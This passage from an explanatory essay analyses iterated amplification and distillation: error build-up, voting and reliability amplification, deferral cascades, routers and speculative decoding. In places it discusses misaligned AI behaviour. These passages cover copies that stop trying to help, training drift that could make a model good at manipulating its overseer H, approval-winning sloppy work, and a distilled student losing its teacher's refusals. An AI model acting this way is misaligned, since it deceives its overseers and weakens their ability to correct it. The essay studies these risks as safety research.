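The first round helps both networks. The last row shows how much a second amplification would add by averaging ten networks that had all learned from the first group. For the smaller network that is 1.41 points, less than the 2.10 points lost in the first distillation, so a second round would probably lower its score. The wider network might gain a little. Allen-Zhu and Li did not run the second distillation, and it could lose less than the first. The second amplification adds less than the first mainly because the students had already learned most of what the first group had learned, so averaging them combines less new information.

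### Less noise or more computation

In self-distillation, the student does as much computation per answer as its teacher. Its advantage comes from getting more out of the training data, by dropping noise or by combining features that different networks learned. That can make d small or even negative in the first rounds of an amplification loop, but the gains eventually stop, as Pareek's floor and Allen-Zhu and Li's second group both show.

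An amplified system can also be right because it takes more steps. The student gets this gain only if it learns a procedure that fits within its own layers. If it does, the next amplified system can start from harder subquestions, and in principle this could continue for many rounds.

A rise in the student's score could come from either source. Developers could separate the two by training a second student on the model's own filtered answers, the control Yu and colleagues used for rephrasing. In a loop, they would have to run this control in every round, because noise reduction could account for most of the progress in round one and almost none by round five.

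### Errors that build up

If each student agrees with its teacher on 99% of questions, and the disagreements fall on a new random set of questions each round, the chance that an answer passes through ten rounds unchanged is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Errors build up faster when an answer depends on several calls, as in the permutation task. They may build up more slowly because the loop keeps retraining the model on easy questions as well as hard ones. Christiano says in the 2020 summary that the rounds would run in parallel with ordinary training, so a later, better teacher could correct an earlier mistake.

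Developers can also distil less often by using more levels of splitting in each round. If each question splits into five, ten rounds with one level use 10 × 6 = 60 calls per training question. Five rounds with two levels reach the same depth with half as many distillations, which leaves 95% of answers unchanged, but they use 5 × 31 = 155 calls.

Another repair is a vote. If three copies each answer correctly 99% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is wrong with probability

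3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

so it is right 99.97% of the time. After ten rounds with a vote in each, 99.7% of the answers are still right. The vote triples the number of calls to assistants.

A vote can also stop errors from multiplying. Suppose H asks five subquestions and needs all five answers to be right, and each distillation adds its own error δ. If ε is the model's error rate, then after one round it is about

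- 5ε + δ without a vote
- 5 × 3ε² + δ with a vote on each subanswer

When δ is 1%, the error without a vote rises from 1% to 6% to 31% in two rounds, while with a vote it settles at about 1.2%. When δ is 2%, the error reaches 9% after ten rounds even with a vote, and then rises steeply. With b subquestions, the threshold for δ is 1/(12b), or about 1.7% for five, so a vote keeps the error low only if the student is already a fairly close copy of its teacher.

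### Reliability amplification

Christiano calls this kind of repair *reliability amplification*. He was more concerned about a small chance that a copy stops trying to help than about ordinary mistakes. The 2020 summary gives the example of Kim, who is very unlikely to steal for fun in any one year. If the chance were 0.01% a year, Kim would have about a 63% chance of stealing at least once in 10,000 years. If there were three Kims and a theft needed the approval of two of them, the chance over the same period would fall to about 0.03%.

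Counting identical answers works for arithmetic but not for open questions. If there are 99 good plans and one bad one, three copies may suggest three different plans, so none has a majority. Christiano therefore has the copies discuss the question, propose actions and vote on which proposals they approve of. This leaves each copy less time for the question itself. It also assumes that the copies are about equally capable, since one very capable bad copy could persuade the others.

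Restoring reliability therefore uses up part of the gain from amplification. Suppose each round of amplification adds 10 points of ability and makes failures five times as common, while each round of reliability amplification halves failures and lowers ability by 4 points. Undoing the extra failures from one round of amplification then takes log 5 / log 2 ≈ 2.3 rounds of reliability amplification, which lowers ability by 9.3 points. That leaves a gain of 0.7 points before any distillation loss. Christiano thought a net gain was quite plausible but not certain.

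### Errors that every copy shares

The vote calculation assumes the three copies make mistakes independently, but they have the same weights. The next table shows what happens if all three make some of their mistakes together.

| Share of the 1% of errors that all copies make together | Right after a vote | Right after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 99.7% |
| Half | 99.49% | 95.0% |
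| All | 99.00% | 90.4% |

Voting can even make answers worse. If each copy independently gets a question wrong 60% of the time, the majority gets it wrong 65% of the time. Readers of Christiano's proposal objected that identical agents add nothing to a vote, and that voting makes failure more likely on questions where it is already likely.

The 2020 summary replies to the first objection in a footnote, arguing that reliability falls with scale only because the copies vary, and that a vote among varying copies can correct errors. This works for random lapses but not for a fault that a particular input triggers every time. In the summary's example, Kim always steals when a crush asks, so if a crush asks all the Kims, they all vote to steal. For such inputs, Christiano proposes *security amplification*, which splits the material so that each copy sees too little of it to be misled. This assumes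 that only long, complicated inputs cause this kind of failure.

Distillation may make the problem worse by turning random errors into shared ones. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, ten students distilled from the same group of teachers differed less from each other than ten separately trained networks did, so averaging them helped less. A developer could keep more variety by training several students from different starting points and on different data, though this would cost more.

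*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique, describes how a shared error can grow over repeated rounds. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan H likes. Training then favours whatever produces acceptable plans fastest. After a few more rounds, the model could be very good at manipulating H, and H would be relying on that model to detect the problem. Random errors partly cancel, so ten rounds of drift of size 1 typically add up to about 3, but they add up to 10 if the drift is always in the same direction. The critique mainly objects that H judges each step by imperfect local criteria, so nothing guarantees where the sequence ends up. Its only concern about distillation itself is the small errors it may add.

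Christiano hopes that a model that wants to keep its user in control would help to correct its own faults. If each round halved the existing drift and then added 1 unit, the drift would settle at 2 units instead of growing. But nobody has measured whether a round removes any drift, or how much. The 2020 summary describes an opposite case, in which slightly sloppy work is quicker and wins more approval, so the model becomes a little less careful in every round.

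### Models trained on their own slower answers

Deep Cogito, which released its first open models in April 2025, says it trains them by iterated distillation and amplification. By its account, the model uses extra computation to produce better answers than it would give directly, and training then builds that improvement into its weights. The company claimed that its models outperformed other open models of the same size. That comparison doesn't measure how much each round gained or lost, and any lead could also come from the models' starting weights or other training data.

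The independent measurements cover only single rounds. Bao and colleagues' same-size students had a small d, but each teacher was a single model, so the experiment had no amplification step. Luo and colleagues amplified Qwen3-8B by having copies of it debate, but the student hardly improved.

The chess engine Leela has a longer record of learning from its own slower play and has been tested in many tournaments. But it also learns from who won each game, which is an outside correction. To show that a language model can keep improving without such a correction, a developer would need to publish three scores for every round: the model answering directly, the amplified system built from it, and the student trained on that system's answers.

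## Running the fast model together with slower computation

When a student falls short of the amplified system, developers can deploy it if they add slower computation to some or all of its answers. They can use the student to guide a search, have it write out its reasoning, pass hard questions to the amplified system, or have a slower model check the student's text during generation. Each option loses some of the speed gained through distillation.

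### Search at run time

The developers can keep the amplification step when they deploy the model, as in AlphaGo Zero, where the network guides a search during real games. In iterated amplification, that means deploying Amplify(H, A[n]), with the last student as the assistant. With five subquestions, each answer takes six calls instead of one, but the system recovers everything the last distillation would have lost. In the earlier loop with a 5% loss per round, that is 4.5 points at the limit. A program or a model has to take over H's role if H is a person, because a person would take too long to split every question.

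The student is useful here even if it is a poor copy. In the critique that MIRI published, Yudkowsky says AlphaGo's training captures some, but not all, of what a short search reveals about winning moves. A search that uses the trained network is stronger than the earlier search, but weaker than one that actually did the extra searching that the training stands in for.

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, ran trees of model calls at answer time for Elicit, a research assistant developed by the organisation Ought. To find out what placebo a medical trial used, for example, one step found the relevant passages and another answered from them. With models from before 2023, the accuracy of their programs rose from 25% to 65% on placebos, from 53% to 70% on whether participants kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.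 Splitting the task wasn't the only cause. On the language-processing questions, a better way of selecting passages raised accuracy to 55%, and most of the remaining gain came from adding worked examples to the prompt. Reppert and colleagues list distillation among the ways to make complicated trees efficient enough to compete with a single call, so they saw run-time trees as too computationally demanding to be the final product.

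### Adjustable reasoning effort

A single call can also do more work by writing out its reasoning, and developers can set roughly how much it writes. OpenAI offers effort levels from none to max, depending on the model. Higher levels generally give better answers but take more time and tokens. Anthropic has a similar setting for how many tokens Claude spends on a request. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude skips written reasoning on simple tasks at the low level, almost always reasons at the high level, which is the default, and has no limit on how long it reasons at max. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* describes the setting as soft guidance, so the model still decides how much reasoning each question needs.

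GPT-5.6 answers directly, without written reasoning, when its effort is set to none. The same weights can therefore serve as both a fast student and a slower system, and the difference between their scores is the improvement from written reasoning. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists low as the minimum effort for GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model.

Written reasoning helps with long chains of dependent steps, but the model has to generate the tokens one after another. A six-call tree whose parts run in parallel may finish sooner than one call that writes 2,000 tokens, even if the tree uses more computation. More effort also doesn't always help. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that Claude Opus 5 at max effort may gain little from the extra tokens and can overthink simpler tasks.

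### Deferral and Chow's rule

Most questions may not need the slower system. In *deferral*, the student answers when it is confident and passes the other questions to the teacher.

The standard rule for when to decline a question comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) and is known as Chow's rule. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs c. If the student's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the student should decline when

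p < 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The student answers only if its confidence is above 80%. It would answer at either 88% or 96%, so its confidence estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

Chow's rule assumes that declining always costs the same. A teacher can also be wrong, and Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for that case. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that the student and the teacher answer a particular question correctly, keeping the question costs 1 − p₁ and deferring it costs 1 − p₂ + c. The student should therefore defer when

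p₂ − p₁ > c

If the teacher is always right, p₂ is 1 and this rule becomes Chow's rule. Otherwise the two can disagree. With c at 0.2 again, both rules defer if the student has a 60% chance of being right and the teacher 95%. If the student has a 40% chance and the teacher 50%, Chow's rule still defers, but this rule keeps the student's answer because the teacher's 10-point advantage is smaller than c. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which the student's confidence alone is a poor guide: when the teacher is good at only some kinds of question, when the correct answers are partly random, and when the questions differ from those in training.

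An amplified system is likely to be this kind of uneven teacher. It could be much better than the student at a long calculation but no better at a question that depends on a fact neither has learned. The student would be uncertain in both cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a student and a teacher answer the same 1,000 questions. The student gets 800 right using 1 unit of compute per question, and the teacher gets 950 right using 100 units per question. The student then defers to the teacher on the 300 questions where its confidence is lowest, which include 160 of its 200 errors.

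- The student keeps 700 questions and gets 660 right.
- The teacher gets 260 of the 300 deferred questions right.
- Together they get 920 right.
- The cost is 1,000 for the student and 30,000 for the teacher, or 31% of the 100,000 it would cost to send everything to the teacher.

Deferral therefore recovers 120 of the 150 right answers by which the student trails the teacher, using an average of 250 units of computation for each. Sending the other 700 questions to the teacher would use another 70,000 units for 30 more right answers, or about 2,300 each.

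The student's cost counts for every question, because it has to answer before anyone knows how confident it is. A system like this, which runs a cheap model first and a more expensive one when needed, is a *cascade*. With c₁ and c₂ as the costs of the two models, its average cost per question is

c₁ + c₂ × (share deferred)

The combination costs less than the teacher alone only if the student keeps more than c₁/c₂ of the questions, which is 1% in the example and about 17% for a student that replaces a six-call tree. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) works out a case in which the larger model costs 2.7 times as much as the small one. If the small model keeps 80% of the questions, the average cost is 1 + 2.7 × 0.2 = 1.54 times that of the small model, which is 43% less than using the larger model alone.

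### When the student's confidence is wrong

In the example, most of the student's errors are on questions it is unsure about. The next table shows the results for the same student and teacher when this isn't the case. In each row, the teacher would still get 950 of the 1,000 questions right if it answered them all.

| Student's confidence | Questions deferred | Student errors among them | Teacher right on them | Total right | Cost, as share of teacher's |
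|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good guide to its errors | 300 | 160 | 260 | 920 | 31% |
| In the right order, but too high | 100 | 70 | 80 | 850 | 11% |
| High on many of its errors | 300 | 80 | 275 | 855 | 31% |
| Unrelated to its errors | 300 | 60 | 285 | 845 | 31% |

In the second row, the student's confidence is too high, so too few questions fall below the threshold. The developers can fix this by raising the threshold, because the answers with the lowest confidence are still the most likely to be wrong. Raising the threshold would not fix the third row, where many wrong answers have confidence as high as right ones, so the cascade does hardly better than if it deferred questions at random.

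The case in the third row is a realistic worry. Dou and colleagues cite studies showing that language models are most overconfident on questions that take a lot of reasoning, which are also the ones where a stronger model would help most. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and suggests a separate threshold for each class of answer.

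Dou and colleagues set the threshold from data instead of relying directly on the student's confidence. Each model answers a question 16 times, and an answer's score is the share of attempts that did not give it. If the student answers A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, A scores 0.375, B scores 0.75, and C and D each score about 0.94. The developers score the correct answers to a set of test questions and choose a cutoff so that at least a share 1 − α of those scores fall under it. With a cutoff of 0.5, only A's score is under the cutoff, so the cascade accepts A. With a cutoff of 0.8, both A and B are under it, so the question goes to the larger model.

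With two models, this keeps the chance that the cascade accepts a wrong answer at or below 2α, so a developer who wants at most 5% can set α to 2.5%. The conditions for this guarantee would be hard to meet with amplification. The guarantee holds only on average across questions, and only if new questions are like the test questions. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't yet work for open-ended questions such as how to improve a transit plan. If the student writes long answers, 16 attempts would take more computation than the six-call tree the student was supposed to replace.

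The developers also need correct answers to set the cutoff, and in amplification they don't have any. They could run the amplified system on a random sample of questions and use its answers instead. This would show how often the fast model disagrees with the amplified system at each level of confidence, but it would miss every error the two systems share.

The student's confidence is also a poor safeguard against rare faults. If distillation has dropped one of the teacher's rare refusals, the student may answer a dangerous request with high confidence, and the request then never reaches the teacher.

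### What cascades and routers have saved

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested cascades drawn from eight language models on five benchmarks. Cascades of two models raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model at the same budget. The gains were largest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and smallest on mathematics and general knowledge. Allowing three or more models did not help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Bouchard used only confidence scores that come with the student's answer at no extra cost.

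Bouchard also derived a formula for how much the choice of questions matters. It uses the *AUROC* of the student's confidence, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For two models, the average gain over deferring the same number of questions at random is

a₁(1 − a₁)(R₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(R₂ − ½)

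where a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of student and teacher, R₁ is the AUROC of the student's confidence for its own answers, and R₂ is the AUROC of the same confidence for the teacher's answers. With accuracies of 80% and 95% and an R₁ of 0.85, the average gain is 5.6 points if the student's confidence is unrelated to the teacher's errors (R₂ = 0.5), but only 3.9 points if it predicts them equally well (R₂ = 0.85). An amplified system consists of copies of the student's predecessor, so the two probably find many of the same questions hard.

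A *router* uses only the question to pick a model, before any model has answered. As *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) explains, a cascade uses compute for every model it calls, so a router saves the compute spent on the student's failed attempt. But the router has to predict which questions the student will get wrong.

Routers have had mixed results. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. The best method cut costs by up to 31.7% without losing accuracy, but several, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did no better than always using the single best model. In a test with 20 small models, 410 questions had at most three models that could answer them, and two of the leading routers got only about 24% of those questions right. *RouterArena* (2025) tested 12 routers and likewise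 found that they made poor use of cheaper models.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect router, one that always picked the right model, would match the best model's quality at 85% lower cost. That figure is an upper limit and depends on the set of models. Reported savings also vary with the test. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) re-examines RouteLLM, an earlier router whose developers claimed to cut costs by more than half. RouteLLM cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on a chat benchmark, but only by 1.49 on GSM8K and 1.41 on a test of general knowledge. On GSM8K it also kept only about 87% of the stronger model's score.

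### Draft and verify

In *speculative decoding*, a fast model drafts several tokens and a slow model checks them. Each possible output is exactly as likely as if the slow model had written it alone. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes the method.

Speculative decoding saves time because a model can check text faster than it can write it. The slow model needs five sequential passes to write five tokens, but it can compute the probability of each of five existing tokens in a single pass because it processes all positions at once.

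Let q(x) be the fast model's probability for a token x, and p(x) the slow model's. For each drafted token:

1. The fast model draws x from q.
2. The system accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
3. If it rejects x, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

Suppose the next word in a report on the transit designs could be "rail", "bus" or "tram".

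| | rail | bus | tram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model, q | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Slow model, p | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Drafted and accepted | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Added after a rejection | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Final probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The fast model proposes "rail" too often, so the system rejects it one time in six. "Tram" is the only word the fast model proposes too rarely, so the system never rejects it and always uses it to replace a rejected word. Overall, the system rejects 20% of proposals.

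The same thing happens with any two models. The system drafts and accepts x with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)). Let β be the sum of these probabilities over all tokens, so a rejection happens with probability 1 − β. The values of max(0, p − q) also add up to 1 − β, so dividing by that total cancels the chance of rejection. The final probability of x is

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

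*A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof from one token to a whole text. The proof doesn't require q to be a good imitation, so a poor one can slow the system down but can't change its answers. The system keeps even the slow model's rare refusals, because the slow model rejects drafts that don't fit its own predictions.

How much time this saves depends on fidelity, not on how often the student is right. The acceptance rate β is 1 minus the *total variation distance* between the two models, as *Not-a-Bandit* (2025) states it, which is half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)|. If the system accepts each token with probability β independently, a draft of k tokens yields on average

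(1 − βᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − β)

tokens for each pass of the slow model. With β = 0.8 and k = 5 that is about 3.7 tokens. The method uses more computation in total, about 1.6 times as much in this case, because the slow model also processes the tokens it rejects. Leviathan and colleagues measured a two- to threefold speed-up on an 11-billion-parameter model that is now old. Even a lookup table of word pairs made translation 1.25 times as fast.

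Some later versions save more time by letting the output differ slightly from the slow model's. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) discusses a rule that accepts a drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/((1 − α)q(x))), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the slow and fast models assign to x. With a larger α, the system accepts more drafts, and the text can move further from what the slow model would have written.

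### Why a tree of calls is harder to check

Speculative decoding has to compute p(x), the slow system's probability for each drafted token, for many tokens in one pass. A tree of calls doesn't provide these probabilities. Its probability of answering "A" depends on every set of subanswers its assistants might give, so computing it exactly would mean summing over all of them. The coordinator's last call does give token probabilities, but only after the assistants have answered, when most of the computation is already done.

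The developers can still use speculative decoding inside the tree. Each call is a single model writing text, so a small draft model can speed up every call without changing the tree's answers, although just as many calls have to wait for others to finish.

The student could also guess subanswers instead of tokens. Leviathan and colleagues took their idea from computer processors, which start a likely next task before confirming that it is needed. In the permutation example, the student could guess that ten steps from 5 lead to 41. One copy would then work out the first ten steps while another works out the next ten from 41. If the first copy also gets 41, the tree has done twenty dependent steps in the time of ten. If not, it discards the second copy's work and redoes those steps from the correct number. The final answer is the same either way. This works for numbers because they can be checked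 for an exact match. Two written assessments of construction risk will almost never match word for word, and accepting similar ones would remove the guarantee that guessing doesn't change the final answer.

### How much slowness a developer can afford

Adding this much slower computation to the student may seem to defeat the purpose of distillation. In the exchange that MIRI published, Yudkowsky wanted a slowdown closer to 20 to 1 than a million to 1 because he didn't think a careful developer could have a large enough lead over other AI projects to allow for more. Christiano called even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed".

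Both meant a slowdown relative to rival systems of similar ability. If the rivals' system takes as much computation as the student alone, most of these options look bad. The deferral example uses 31% of the teacher's computation per question on average, but 31 times the student's. To stay within Christiano's factor of ten, the student could defer only 90 of the 1,000 questions, so at most 890 answers would be right. A single level of splitting takes six calls, which is within the limit. Speculative decoding makes the system faster, so a tree that takes 20 times as long as the student might take 7 to 10 times as long with it.

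The comparison has changed since 2018, however, because rivals now use slow computation too. Companies sell multi-agent systems, and developers can pay for higher reasoning effort. If a rival's best answers also come from long reasoning or many calls, an amplified system has to be compared with those, and the ratio may be much smaller than ten. The cost per answer also matters less when few answers are needed. A city choosing between two transit designs can easily pay for a hundred model calls, but a company answering a billion short questions a day can't pay for a hundred calls on each one.

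Some of the slowdown could come during development instead of use. In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader assumed that distillation used only supervised learning that people could trust, and guessed how long it would take to build a safe system by amplification compared with building the most capable system by any method. He gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long and a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long. None of the arrangements for running the student would reduce such a delay, because the restrictions apply during training.
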